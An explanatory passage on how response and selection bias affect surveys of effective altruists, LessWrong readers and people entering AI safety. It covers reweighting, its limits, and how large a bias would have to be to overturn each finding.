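80,000 Hours' user survey asked when people had first engaged with the charity. A software fault recorded anyone who skipped the question as having answered 2011, the first year on the list. The charity noticed and discarded all the 2011 answers, including the real ones. Otherwise, the survey would have greatly overstated the number of early users.

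### What reweighting can repair

When a survey has too many of one kind of person, analysts can give each of those people's answers less weight. Sarah (2024), who works on the EA Forum, reported on a survey of 609 of its users, about 79% of whom said they were considerably or highly engaged with effective altruism, compared with 49% in the EA Survey. Rethink Priorities reweighted the answers by engagement, gender, how often people visited the forum and whether they had posted or commented there.

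If we corrected for engagement alone and used the 49% as the target, each highly engaged person would count as 0.62 of a person and each of the others as 2.4. The results would then have the right mix of engagement, but the 609 answers would give only about as much precision as 400 from a sample that had the right mix to begin with.

The same method can change the ranking of how people first heard of effective altruism in the 2024 EA Survey. Among highly engaged respondents, 19.9% had first heard of it from a personal contact and 13.9% from 80,000 Hours. Among the less engaged, the figures were 15.6% and 18.2%. If only a fifth of all effective altruists were highly engaged (an invented figure), personal contacts would account for 16.5% and 80,000 Hours for 17.3%, which would put 80,000 Hours first. LessWrong's share would barely change, because it didn't differ clearly between the two groups.

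The gender imbalance also makes little difference to the overall shares. Men were about twice as likely as women to have come through LessWrong in 2024, but if half of all effective altruists were women, LessWrong's share would fall only from about 6.5% to 5.7%. In *EA Survey 2022*, 18.4% of men and 30.2% of everyone else had come through a personal contact. If half the respondents had been men, the overall figure would have been about 24% instead of 22.6%.

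It is hard to know the right mix of respondents. Pollsters can check their samples against a census or an election result, but nobody has a list of all effective altruists, let alone of everyone who has tried to enter AI safety. The forum's team used the EA Survey as its benchmark for engagement, but that survey probably has too few of the less engaged people, and reweighting another survey to match it would carry over the same error.

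Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that, even with the right target, reweighting only works if the people in each group who didn't answer resemble those who did. Suppose that, among highly engaged people, those who came through LessWrong are twice as likely to answer as the rest. Reducing the weight of all highly engaged respondents would leave LessWrong's share of that group just as inflated. Reweighting also can't account for people who have left, because there are no answers from them to weight.

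For these reasons, Rethink Priorities mostly checks how much its results vary between groups of respondents instead of publishing a single corrected figure. It compares people who arrived through different links, people with different levels of engagement, and people who were quick or slow to respond, since slow responders may resemble those who never answered. In 2020, the share of men ranged from 59% among people who had followed a link someone shared to 83% among those who had asked for an email after an earlier survey. The true figure is probably well inside that range, because neither group could make up nearly the whole movement.

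### Which findings survive

The table shows how large a response bias would have to be to explain each finding entirely. For a change over time, it gives the factor by which one group's response rate, relative to other people's, would have to change between the two surveys. For a comparison between two influences in one survey, it gives the ratio needed between the response rates of the people who named each, ignoring the overlap between the two groups.

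| Finding | Bias needed to remove it |
|---|---|
| LessWrong's share of first contacts with effective altruism fell, 2014 to 2024 | 7.5 times |
| More people named Yudkowsky's writing than the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, 2023 | 7.4 times |
| 80,000 Hours' share of first contacts rose, 2014 to 2024 | 3.2 times |
| More people named university groups than Yudkowsky's writing, 2023 | 2.2 times |
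| More LessWrong respondents had read nearly all the Sequences in 2022 than in 2016 | 2.2 times |
| Fewer had done so in 2016 than in 2014 | 1.3 times |

Rethink Priorities estimated that roughly 19% of Giving What We Can's members took the 2018 EA Survey. It estimated rates for more involved groups too, including about 40% for EA Forum members and between 31% and 50% for members of particular local groups. The highest of these rates is 2.6 times the lowest, so response bias by a factor of two or three is quite possible, but a factor of seven would be extraordinary.

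LessWrong's decline as a way into effective altruism is the most secure of these findings. It appears in comparisons of both survey years and cohorts, and only an extraordinary bias could account for it. The size of the decline is much less certain than its direction.

Yudkowsky's lead over the online course is about as unlikely to come from selection bias, if we treat it as evidence only about people who entered the field before the course was well established.

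The follow-up of BlueDot's 2022 course depends much less on who chose to answer or what they remembered, because the organisers looked people up and used their application forms. Some applicants may have exaggerated their interest to get a place, so the course could have won over more than 20 of the 123 people who later worked in AI safety. For that number to reach half of the 123, though, more than 40 people must have claimed career plans they didn't have.

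The growth of 80,000 Hours is probably real, though some of it comes from the charity's own promotion. The bias needed to explain away the growth falls from 3.2 to 2.2 when people who reached the 2024 survey through the charity's link are excluded. The newest cohorts also name 80,000 Hours more often than older ones do, which is harder to explain by promotion unless it mainly reached newcomers.

The lead of university groups over Yudkowsky's writing is less certain. Part of the sample came from recruiting organisations, so people who came through groups could plausibly be overrepresented by a factor of two.

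The trends in how much LessWrong readers had read are the least reliable findings. Changes in who took the census could have produced both the fall in 2016 and the later rise. Minimum counts are more reliable because they don't depend on who skipped the census. For example, at least 72 first-time respondents in 2022 had read half or more of the Sequences.
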